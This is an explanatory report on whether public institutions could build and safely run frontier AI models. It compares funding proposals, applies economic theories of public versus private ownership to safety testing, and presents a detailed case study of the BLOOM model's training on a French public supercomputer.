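# Could public institutions build and safely run frontier AI? The record of non-corporate software and computing projects

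## What a public frontier AI project would have to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best available at the time. A few private companies, most of them American, make nearly all of today's frontier models. Some researchers and politicians want governments, universities or nonprofit consortia to build them too. A public project is one that these institutions lead and mainly fund, even if companies supply parts or staff.

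The case for a public frontier AI project has grown stronger as models have become more capable. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, called for public frontier systems for academic research after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI had used an internal model that outside researchers could not access, even by paying. Governments outside the United States also have to consider that they could lose access to American models. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, in June 2026, and allied countries lost access as a side effect.

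Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in the Washington Examiner (*The government has no business in AI*, 2026) that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". Nobody can point to a public project that has built and safely run frontier AI, so supporters and critics of the idea both argue from other things that governments and nonprofits have built, such as websites, supercomputers, particle accelerators, free software and smaller language models. How relevant those cases are depends on what a frontier AI project would have to do.

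### How a frontier model is made

Developers start by gathering trillions of words of text and computer code, much of it from the public internet. They remove duplicates and low-quality material, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a neural network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The network is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and after every batch of text the training software changes them slightly to improve the next predictions. Pretraining occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months.

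A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through long problems, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The developer can then deploy the model by running it on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing its parameters, also known as weights. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. If the developer also publishes the training data, code and methods, the model is fully open.

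The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a rule of thumb gives it closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. On GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that takes about 4.2 million GPU-hours, the unit in which public computing centres usually grant time for AI work. Ten thousand such GPUs would finish in a little over 17 days. With three times as many parameters and three times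 as many tokens, the same machines would need about five months.

The formula covers one successful run and leaves out experiments, failed attempts and most of post-training. The low costs quoted for some Chinese models are misleading for the same reason. Leicht accepts that the final run for a 2025 model may have cost only a few million dollars, but says that the research before it, the post-training and the compute used by the developer's own coding agents each cost far more.

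### Building once, keeping up, operating safely

To train one model near the frontier, a public body needs chips, data and a competent team at the same time, but only once. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of mid-sized countries could do this within a few years on computers that already exist or are on the way. They add that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment.

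The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures are extrapolated from past growth, and the memo includes a warning about their reliability. The training figures also leave out salaries. If the projections are wrong, they may well be too low. The memo notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while its own projection for that year is $1.1 billion. A project that buys all its chips at once would also have to replace them in about four years, because hardware wears out.

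Leicht gives another reason why building frontier models repeatedly is harder than building the first one. The leading companies now use their best models to do much of the work of building the next ones. A public project starts without such a model and has to rent one from a competitor, who may refuse. According to Leicht, a frontier model, once built, "helps for about three months".

The third task is to operate the system safely. Besides chips, this requires funding for safety engineering, which includes the testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and incident response that keep a system from causing serious harm. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries pool their efforts in one civilian project. It would build highly secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make more capable systems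 safe, and only then scale up. Brundage observes that there are now big, insecure AI data centres and small, secure ones. A single project well ahead of everyone else could also slow down when a safety problem turned up, which competing companies find hard. A public project that trailed the companies would not have this advantage.

Safety also conflicts with openness, one of the main attractions of public AI, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet. The most detailed of the public proposals, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, therefore has three stages of release. Its institution would publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. At that last stage it would need a product team and round-the-clock operations, much as AI companies do.

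### What the proposals ask for

The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, made its case in two reports. *CERN for AI* (2024), published under the center's former name, covers the hardware and the price, and *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes a design for the institution. Both are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Abecassis and colleagues also use CERN as a precedent, in their case for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to reach the frontier alone.

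American proposals draw on a different approach, the public option, in which government provides a service alongside private suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose publicly owned data centres, models trained on them, and government-employed staff. They would also regulate private AI companies like utilities. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asked what would then stop AI development from moving to countries without such rules. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the government take over two companies that already have frontier models if investors abandon them, rather than build its own models.

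Leicht's plan belongs with these, although Leicht is a sceptic who priced the project to show what a serious attempt would involve.

| Proposal | Money | Computing | Staff | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Center for Future Generations | €30–35bn over three years | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on at most five campuses | 3,000, at an average cost of €500,000 a year | EU Joint Undertaking |
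| Abecassis and colleagues | No fixed budget | Members' pooled machines, existing and planned | No number; would draw emigrant researchers home | Left to the founding members |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | No figure | Publicly owned data centres and cloud | Government employees in place of contractors | Federal public option |
| Schneier and Sanders | No figure | The companies' computing operations, run like a utility | The companies' staff, on civil-service pay | Nationalised laboratories |
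| Leicht | About $500bn over four years | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips | About 3,000 technical staff; $65bn for all personnel | State-backed vehicle run like a private company |

The two years between the estimates explain only part of the enormous gap between the first row and the last. Each GB200 superchip holds two Blackwell processors, so Leicht asks for seven or eight times as many processors as the other plan. Both plans assume about 3,000 people, but Leicht budgets about $3.3 million per person per year for the main technical staff, because a public project has no shares to offer and must match the companies' stock awards in cash. About $80 billion of Leicht's total is for keeping the support of voters and industries through measures such as electricity subsidies, an expense the other estimates leave out. Leicht admits to being no expert on chips and data centres and says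 the numbers could be well off.

The two plans also have different aims. *CERN for AI* says the EU "shouldn't try to beat" American companies at their current methods. It proposes pursuing several neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI, and training large models partly for the experience. A public option need not lead the field either. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes the aim as a "competitive baseline" that private products must meet or beat to win business. A model some way behind the best could provide that baseline, but it would not meet the needs of Koukoulopoulos's mathematicians, who want what the companies keep to themselves.

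European proponents disagree about legal form. The Centre for Future Generations favours a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for public-private research partnerships that can set its own pay. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who head a European network of AI laboratories, want a treaty-based centre. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, they warn against diluting the CERN model of independence and stability. A treaty protects an institution from the next budget round, but it takes years to negotiate, and at the growth rates above, each year of delay more than doubles the price of the training run.

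Staffing looks like the weakest part of most of these plans. Abecassis and colleagues are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes people who left home long ago and now work in California, so it shows people a project could approach, not necessarily people it could hire. Schneier and Sanders would let go anyone unwilling to accept civil-service pay. If rival companies could still afford to hire them, the new national laboratories might lose the people who made the takeover worthwhile.

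The public money available is less than the cost of either priced plan. Koukoulopoulos lists C$2 billion over five years for computing in Canada and up to €10 billion in EU funds for as many as seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres.

### The sceptics' case

Nighohossian raises the general objection to state production, that governments administer well-defined programmes tolerably but do not build commercial products quickly. They would also have to compete for scarce engineers and chips with the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over where the data centres go, and each new administration could decide which newspapers the model should trust. Nighohossian cites as evidence the tax authority's ageing software and Healthcare.gov, the US health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. Sitaraman and Pascal draw the opposite lesson from Healthcare.gov,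 which they say shows what happens when government contracts out its technical work and keeps no experts of its own.

In a 2026 comment on the economics blog Silicon Continent, someone who co-wrote a CERN for AI proposal said they had "definitely moved away" from the idea of a state-financed rival to the leading companies. They still want Europe to build more computing capacity, but they distrust strategies that rely on open-weight models, because independent tests suggest these are falling further behind. This is a single comment, and it includes little of the reasoning.

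Leicht argues that a project that aims for the frontier and settles for second place has wasted its money. If the United States restricts access to its best models, and wealth and security depend on them, a model some months behind gives no protection. If it does not restrict access, buying access is cheaper than building. Leicht says readers can take the $500 billion plan either as a programme to follow or as a demonstration that such a project would never work, and expects that no group of governments will fund it.

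The dilemma assumes that these are the only two cases. Access could also become more expensive, less reliable or subject to political conditions without ending, and a government's own second-rate model would then be useful as a fallback and in bargaining. Silicon Continent argues roughly this when it recommends staying several tiers behind to keep some options open. Leicht concedes part of this, accepting that followers slightly weaken the leaders' hold and suit work with confidential data. The disagreement is therefore less about whether governments could reach the frontier than about how useful a model that fell short would be.

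### Which past projects count as evidence

All of these plans depend on companies. The chips come from Nvidia or a similar firm, and American export rules apply to them. Leicht would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral, the French AI developer, and recruit mostly former employees of the leading laboratories, openly to acquire those laboratories' methods. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, also expect to bring in people from industry, because Europe is chronically late with infrastructure. Even the safety rules in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would build on those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves. CERN is also working with a company. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral to develop a model for particle physics, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation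 models for physics* (2026). No budget or timetable was disclosed.

Projects can be non-corporate to different degrees, depending on who made the decisions, who paid, and who still had the know-how when the contract ended. When a university runs a supercomputer that a company built, public bodies may have made the decisions and paid for the machine while the know-how stayed with the company.

Past projects can inform a forecast only if they form a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one for their results to carry over. Five questions test the likeness:

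- Did the project train a large general-purpose model, or make something else, such as a benefits website?
- Did it work at anything like the scale of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips?
- Did it have to produce something competitive every few months, or could it spend ten years on one machine?
- Could it hire and keep scarce specialists, or did it live on contractors, short grants and volunteers?
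- If it went wrong, was the result a late website, or a danger to people who had never used it?

Hardly any case resembles a public frontier AI project on all five criteria. Healthcare.gov was a different kind of task, but it faced similar procurement rules and political exposure. CERN comes close in scale but has worked on much longer timelines. University language model projects involve the right kind of work but are much too small.

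How much each answer matters depends on what one wants to predict. Task and scale matter mostly for whether a public body could build a frontier model once, while speed and staffing matter mostly for whether it could keep up. The hazard matters most for safe operation. The accident record of a public laboratory that has handled dangerous viruses for decades is better evidence of whether a public body could run frontier AI safely than the clean record of a university whose model was too weak to hurt anyone, even though the laboratory has never trained a language model.

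## What economic theory predicts about public and private builders

Economists have a well-developed theory of when a government should produce something itself and when it should pay a company to do so. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the best-known version and applies the theory to prisons. It starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. If a government could write down every detail of the service it wanted, it could get the same result from an employee as from a contractor. Ownership matters because the owner of the prison, laboratory or data centre decides whatever the contract leaves out, a power economists call the residual right of control.

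Control in this sense is different from a share of the profits. R Street, a think tank, opposes both outright nationalisation of AI and "soft" versions such as public equity stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. In the model, such a stake would change how a company treats safety only if it let the government approve or block the company's decisions. A publicly owned data centre can count as private if a company buys the right to run it for five years, because the company has residual control during that time.

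### Two kinds of effort

A manager runs a facility and can put effort into cutting costs (e) or into improving quality (i), both measured in dollars. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality, which costs the public b(e). Improvements are worth β(i) after their own expenses. The total gain to society is therefore

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

The manager and the government can both see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so no contract can reward or punish it. Instead, they bargain afterwards and split the gains from any deal equally. The table gives the conditions for the best possible outcome (the "first-best") and for each kind of ownership, where c′, b′ and β′ are the effects of one more dollar of effort.

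| | Cost-cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½ β′ = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2) β′ = 1 |

In the ideal case, which economists call the first-best, the manager cuts costs until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar more than the harm it causes, and improves quality until the last dollar of effort yields one dollar of benefit.

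A private owner can cut costs without permission, keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, so b′ is missing from the second row and private owners cut costs too far. To be paid for an improvement, however, the owner has to negotiate with the government and give up half the gain, so private owners put too little effort into quality.

A public employee needs the government's permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. The government counts the harm before it approves a cut, so b′ again affects the employee's incentive to look for cuts. The employee receives only half of the fraction λ of the gain that the government could not obtain by handing the idea to a replacement. λ is 1 for an irreplaceable employee and 0 for one whom anybody could replace. Both kinds of effort are too low, and effort on quality is lower than under a private owner unless λ is 1.

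Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less, while its quality may be better or worse. They had little evidence from prisons. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, mostly because they paid guards less. When Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. The state played down the figures because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are too few to support a general conclusion.

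### Safety testing as the unwritten quality

Hart and colleagues point out that regulation is also an incomplete contract. Their reasoning therefore applies to AI companies that sell to the public under safety rules, even though the government does not buy most of what those companies sell.

Safety testing is a good example of "quality" in this sense. A rule can require a developer to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it is much harder to specify how inventive the testers should be, or how worrying an ambiguous result has to be before the developer delays a launch. The prison standards had the same weakness, since they required 120 hours of training in a guard's first year and listed the topics but barely specified how good the training should be.

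A numerical example shows how much depends on the unseen harm. Suppose that a developer can save c(e) = 20√e, in millions of dollars, by shortening its tests, and that every dollar saved does h dollars of harm that no rule covers. (This is simpler than the original model, where harm grows at least in proportion to effort.) Improvements are worth β(i) = 20√i, and λ is 0.8. The private owner then spends 100 on cost-cutting and saves 200, whatever the harm. With h at 0.5, the public manager spends 4 and saves 40. The total gains to society, in millions of dollars, are:

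| Harm per dollar saved | First-best | Private owner | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 200 | 175 | 128 |
| $0.20 | 164 | 135 | 105 |
| $0.50 | 125 | 75 | 80 |
| $0.80 | 104 | 15 | 67 |

Public ownership becomes better than private ownership once cost cutting does more than about 46 cents of harm per dollar saved. If improvements are worth twice as much, with β(i) = 40√i, the threshold rises to about 69 cents. This complicates the choice for frontier AI, because both the possible harm and the value of innovation are very large. Hart and colleagues found the same combination in schools and hospitals, where their results gave no clear answer.

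They also assume that the harm never exceeds the saving, but people who worry about AI catastrophes fear that it could. Suppose each dollar saved does three dollars of harm. A government that understood this would forbid the cut in its own laboratory, and the total gain would be 64. Now suppose that officials cannot tell a thorough test from a poor one. The private owner cuts as before, and society loses 425. The public manager also gets approval to cut, but gains less from cutting and so cuts less, and society loses 112. Public ownership still gives the better result, but it now produces a loss instead of a gain. The case for public AI therefore depends heavily on officials being able to recognise a poor test.

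Two of the paper's other applications are closer to AI than prisons are. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for developing weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much. They favour public control of the armed forces and of nuclear stockpiles. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could act against a private owner only after the owner broke the contract, which might be too late. By analogy, companies should build frontier models and public bodies should operate the dangerous ones. The analogy is imperfect, since a company that has trained a model for the government still knows how to train another.

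### Staff who care about the work

So far the manager has cared only about money. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study organisations whose workers also want the work to succeed, such as doctors, teachers and researchers. In their model, a worker's effort equals the probability of success, and the worker chooses effort equal to the bonus for success plus the value the worker places on success. If the worker has no tempting offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and to the worker.

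If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A worker who also values success personally, at 0.2, gets a bonus of 0.2 but succeeds 40 percent of the time. A public AI laboratory that attracts people who share its aims could therefore pay less than a company and get more effort, which would partly offset the weak incentives that Hart and colleagues describe.

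The discount is limited because, when outside offers are good, the bonus has to match them, minus the worker's own motivation. If an unmotivated worker would need a bonus of 0.7 to turn down those offers, the employer cannot afford that worker and would have to pay a motivated one 0.5. Private AI salaries could rise well past that point. Leicht in effect assumes that they already have, by budgeting cash to match company stock awards.

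Missions also change. Besley and Ghatak observe that an election can put someone with different aims in charge of a public body, and that staff then lose motivation until people who share the new aims replace them. A multinational AI project might have this problem from the start, because some members would want open science and others military security, and a compromise may not strongly motivate anyone. Companies can have missions too. Besley and Ghatak give the Body Shop as an example, and OpenAI had a nonprofit board.

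A motivated workforce can also resist change, even change that would save money. In an AI laboratory, safety researchers might refuse to shorten a test, or academics might refuse to adopt the secrecy that a dangerous model requires.

### Projects that nobody closes

An organisation has a soft budget constraint if it can expect a rescue when it overspends. The economist János Kornai first set out the idea in 1976 with socialist firms in mind. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), he objects to confining it to them, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) treats it as a general problem.

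Rescuing an over-budget project can be sensible at the time. Suppose a government has spent €10 billion on an AI project that needs €4 billion more and will be worth €5 billion when complete. The €10 billion is gone either way, so finishing gains €1 billion, even though the project as a whole loses €9 billion. Politicians have a further reason to pay if cancelling the project would embarrass them. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to control costs or admit early that the design is wrong.

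*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* connects this idea to the model of public and private ownership. It attributes government managers' weak incentives to their softer budgets, whereas Hart and colleagues assumed that public managers are easier to replace. If that is right, a credible limit on funding might strengthen incentives at a public laboratory, while giving its head a secure job would not help much.

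However, a soft budget has an advantage for safety, because a laboratory can spend three months testing if it will survive the delay. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that many AI start-ups could lose their investors if they fall behind. Private companies can have soft budgets too, if they expect the government to bail them out.

### Do competition and liability already solve the problem?

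Competition should discipline a company whose customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues show that private firms reach the first-best outcome in the extreme case where competition is perfect and the government doesn't need to be the buyer. Competition probably corrects many AI faults. A chatbot that invents company policies annoys the businesses that pay for it, and the developer that fixes the problem wins customers. But a customer loses little when a model helps a stranger attack a third party, so competition probably does less to prevent that kind of harm.

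Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and wants compulsory insurance for catastrophes, makes the same distinction between frequent accidents that hurt customers and rare disasters that hurt others. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers would cover, while many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. But Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, citing reports that leading companies rushed dangerous-capability tests or ran them only after release. *Certified Safe (2024)* describes one such case, in which OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed up testing to meet a launch date. These reports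 are evidence that commercial pressure can affect safety work, but they cannot establish that a public laboratory would have waited.

Liability also works less well when developers are more optimistic than society. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) prove in a formal model that charging a developer for the harm it actually causes does not align its choices with society's if it expects less harm than society does. A company that thinks disaster is nearly impossible gives little weight to having to pay for one. They propose that a regulator either approve a model or order a limited trial, then decide after the trial whether to allow full release. The state could then block a release without owning anything, which weakens the argument for public ownership. But the company would still control everything the regulator did not review, including much of how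 it trained and secured the model.

### Politicians in a hurry

Public ownership has an advantage in these models because the official cares about the harm. Hart and colleagues drop that assumption in one part of their paper. There, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because private contracts bring larger bribes, and politicians who reward their supporters with public jobs privatise too little. A politician who wants to announce a national AI model before an election is more like the official in the numerical example who could not see the harm, since both would approve the shorter test. If the politician also rewarded speed with money and promotion, the manager's incentive to cut corners would change from weak to strong.

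Rivalry between states could also lead public builders to sacrifice safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* sets out a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and acknowledges that other states might respond by racing and take shortcuts on safety or security. *From Principles to Rules (2024)* cites a model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to explain why companies might sacrifice safety if they expect the winner to take everything. A defence ministry that expected the same would also have a reason to sacrifice safety.

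Legislators cannot prevent this by writing better instructions alone. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that Congress cannot easily foresee every choice involved in building and using government AI, let alone set rules for all of them in advance. A public laboratory therefore works under an incomplete contract too, and much depends on who makes the decisions its instructions don't cover.

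### Predictions

The theories make different predictions for building a model once, keeping up and operating safely:

- **Building once.** Ownership should matter least when a project can specify its goal in advance, such as reproducing a published method at a known scale. Public projects with enough money and chips should manage this, though at a higher cost than companies. Repeated failures by well-funded projects would count against the theory.
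- **Keeping up.** Public laboratories should fall further behind after their first success, because their managers gain less from each improvement. A public laboratory that kept pace for several generations on a comparable budget would be strong evidence against this.
- **Stopping.** Failing public projects should receive more money and last longer than failing private ones. Prompt cancellations would suggest that governments can keep budgets hard after all.
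- **Hiring.** Public bodies should be able to recruit people who believe in the work at below-market pay, but lose them when private offers rise or a new government changes the mission. If such people refuse from the start, motivation is too weak to help.
- **Operating safely.** Public operators should skip fewer of the safety steps that nobody can write into a rule, but they should also be slower to invent better ones. If they cut corners as often as companies when the deadlines are similar, ownership gives little protection. Their record should also be worse where political leaders demand speed or where officials lack the expertise to judge the work.

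## BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is the earliest large test of the prediction that a public project can reproduce a published method at a known scale. BigScience, a mostly volunteer collaboration, trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government paid for, and released it in July 2022. The method came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. BLOOM is far too weak to compete with the models of 2026, but its makers wrote down almost everything they did, including what broke.

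### A company's idea on a public machine

In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began talking with two French public bodies: GENCI, which provides the national supercomputers, and IDRIS, the centre that operates the Jean Zay supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wolf and the two bodies discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs could do for AI and soon settled on a model of around 100 billion parameters. At the time, companies trained most such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers.

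The project applied for computing time and invited others to join. Ten planned working groups grew to 30, which covered engineering, data, testing, law, ethics and the carbon footprint. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions from 365 of them, and counted 38 countries. Hugging Face's announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), gives more than 70 countries, presumably because it uses a broader definition of participant.

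Far fewer people did the engineering. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 names under that heading. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits more than half a dozen of the company's full-time employees with running the training from start to finish, and adds that the company paid for all the infrastructure except Jean Zay. The training software combined Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The DeepSpeed team spent many weeks on the project, and the Megatron-LM team gave advice throughout. IDRIS staff looked after the supercomputer.

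BLOOM was therefore only partly a public project. The French state provided the computing time, worth an estimated €3 million. Hugging Face paid many of the core engineers, and the three companies kept much of the expertise afterwards, although BigScience published its code and logs. BLOOM is limited as evidence that governments can train large models, because a company started the project and did much of the hardest work.

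### Splitting one model across 384 processors

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 processors, eight to a server, and kept another 32 in reserve. Each A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. BLOOM's parameters alone took up 329 gigabytes, and a full saved copy of the training state took up 2.3 terabytes, about the memory of 29 processors, so the engineers had to split the work in three ways at once.

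- In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text. After every step they pool their corrections, so that the copies stay identical.
- In pipeline parallelism, consecutive layers of the network sit on different processors, and the text passes from one to the next as on an assembly line. If a whole batch went through in one piece, all but one of the processors would be idle at any moment, so the software cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another.
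- In tensor parallelism, several processors share the arithmetic inside a single layer. Each multiplies the input by its own slice of a large table of parameters, and then they combine the results. This takes so much communication that the slices normally have to stay inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

Multiplying the three numbers gives the total number of processors. For example, cutting each layer into 4 slices and the stack of layers into 12 stages spreads one copy of the model over 48 processors, so eight copies use all 384.

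### The run and its cost

Training lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. For 384 processors that makes about 1,078,000 GPU-hours, close to the 1,082,990 given in the journal version of *BLOOM* (2024). The training text, a collection called ROOTS, came to about 341 billion tokens. BigScience repeated 25 billion of them, which makes 366 billion in all. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives

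6 × 1.76 × 10¹¹ × 3.66 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

Dividing this by the GPU-hours gives an average of about 10¹⁴ operations per second for each processor. Le Scao and colleagues measured 1.56 × 10¹⁴ in their fastest configuration, half the chip's theoretical maximum. Stoppages account for some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because speed measurements often include operations that the software repeats to save memory, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

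Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final training run caused about 37 percent of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and that trial runs and tests caused most of the rest. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, the whole project needed about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run. The €3 million figure also excludes all salaries.

### What broke

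The worst failure came before BLOOM's training run started. BigScience had followed a 13-billion-parameter trial with one of 104 billion parameters, which Hugging Face's engineers judged a complete failure after several months. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, kept shooting up without recovering. The project's code page, *Research workshop on large language models*, describes the trial more favorably, as an unusually wide model meant for learning how to deal with such instabilities.

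The main suspected cause was the trial's number format, FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,500, so even 256 × 256 is too large. BF16 needs the same memory and covers a far wider range, but it is less precise. Training tolerates this because later steps correct small errors. The older processors available for the trial did not support BF16, but the A100s did, and shortly before the run Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft wrote the software to use it.

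It may not have been the only cause. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) also blame "data that had a lot of garbage in it", and credit cleaner text and an extra layer that kept the numbers entering the network in a steady range. According to another chapter of the same handbook, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the software's default starting weights were also much too large. BigScience cut their typical size from 0.02 to 0.0048. The final run combined all of these changes, which was sensible with only one attempt at full size, but it means nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

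The software also froze in new ways when the engineers moved to the full 48 servers. They fixed this by making the processors start operations in strict order and splitting the parameters into smaller groups for updating. During the run, one or two processors failed each week. The software saved the model every three hours, so each crash erased an hour and a half of training on average, and training continued on spare servers while IDRIS replaced the broken part. Several times, a bug in the data-loading software or full disks stopped the run for five to ten hours. The job scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the team wrote a kill switch that everyone else could use. The loss spiked once and recovered within 200 steps. For most of the four months, one person was enough to monitor the run.

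Hugging Face's engineers praise the IDRIS administrators for quick support. Their only serious complaint is that they got the A100s at the last moment, when the end date of their allocation was already fixed. They call the two months before training began the hardest part of the project.

### How good the model was

The best independent comparison from the time is HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ran many models on the same English tests. Le Scao and colleagues reproduce its accuracy ranking of 28 models, in which BLOOM came tenth. The original GPT-3 was seventh, and OPT, a model of the same size that Meta released two months before BLOOM, was fourth. Three models about a third of BLOOM's size also beat it. A version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had post-training and is thought to be as large as BLOOM, came first.

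BigScience had thus come close to a two-year-old model, while the leading companies had moved on to newer ones. The table compares BLOOM with other models, using the sizes their developers published.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
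| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-13B (Meta) | 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 77 |

A common explanation for BLOOM's weak results is that the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Weeks after training began, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that ratio, BLOOM's compute would have suited a model with about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, three times the text in ROOTS. BigScience responded by adding the 25 billion repeated tokens, which barely changed the ratio.

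BLOOM's low ratio of training tokens to parameters cannot explain why it scored below GPT-3 and OPT, because their ratios were even lower. It does help explain why BLOOM became outdated so quickly. In February 2023 Meta reported that LLaMA-13B, trained with a fifth of BLOOM's compute, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

The number of languages better explains the gap to GPT-3 and OPT. BLOOM was trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and English made up only about 30 percent of ROOTS. BLOOM's training data therefore included about 110 billion tokens of English, while GPT-3's included well over twice as much. Tenth place on an English-only benchmark is a decent result for a model trained on that amount of English.

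Le Scao and colleagues doubt that training on other languages made BLOOM worse at English. They tested BLOOM and OPT on six English tasks, with one worked example for each, and BLOOM scored higher on four and tied on two. But average scores on most of the tasks were close to chance, so the test could hardly have detected such an effect.

Training on many languages also had benefits. BLOOM was better than OPT at summarising text in several languages, and its translations between major languages were often as good as those of M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation. The benefits were much smaller for languages that were rarer in the training data. BLOOM scored 1.3 for translation between Swahili and Yoruba, compared with 45 from English to French on the same scale. ROOTS contained only about 170 kilobytes of Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, which is about the length of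 a novella.

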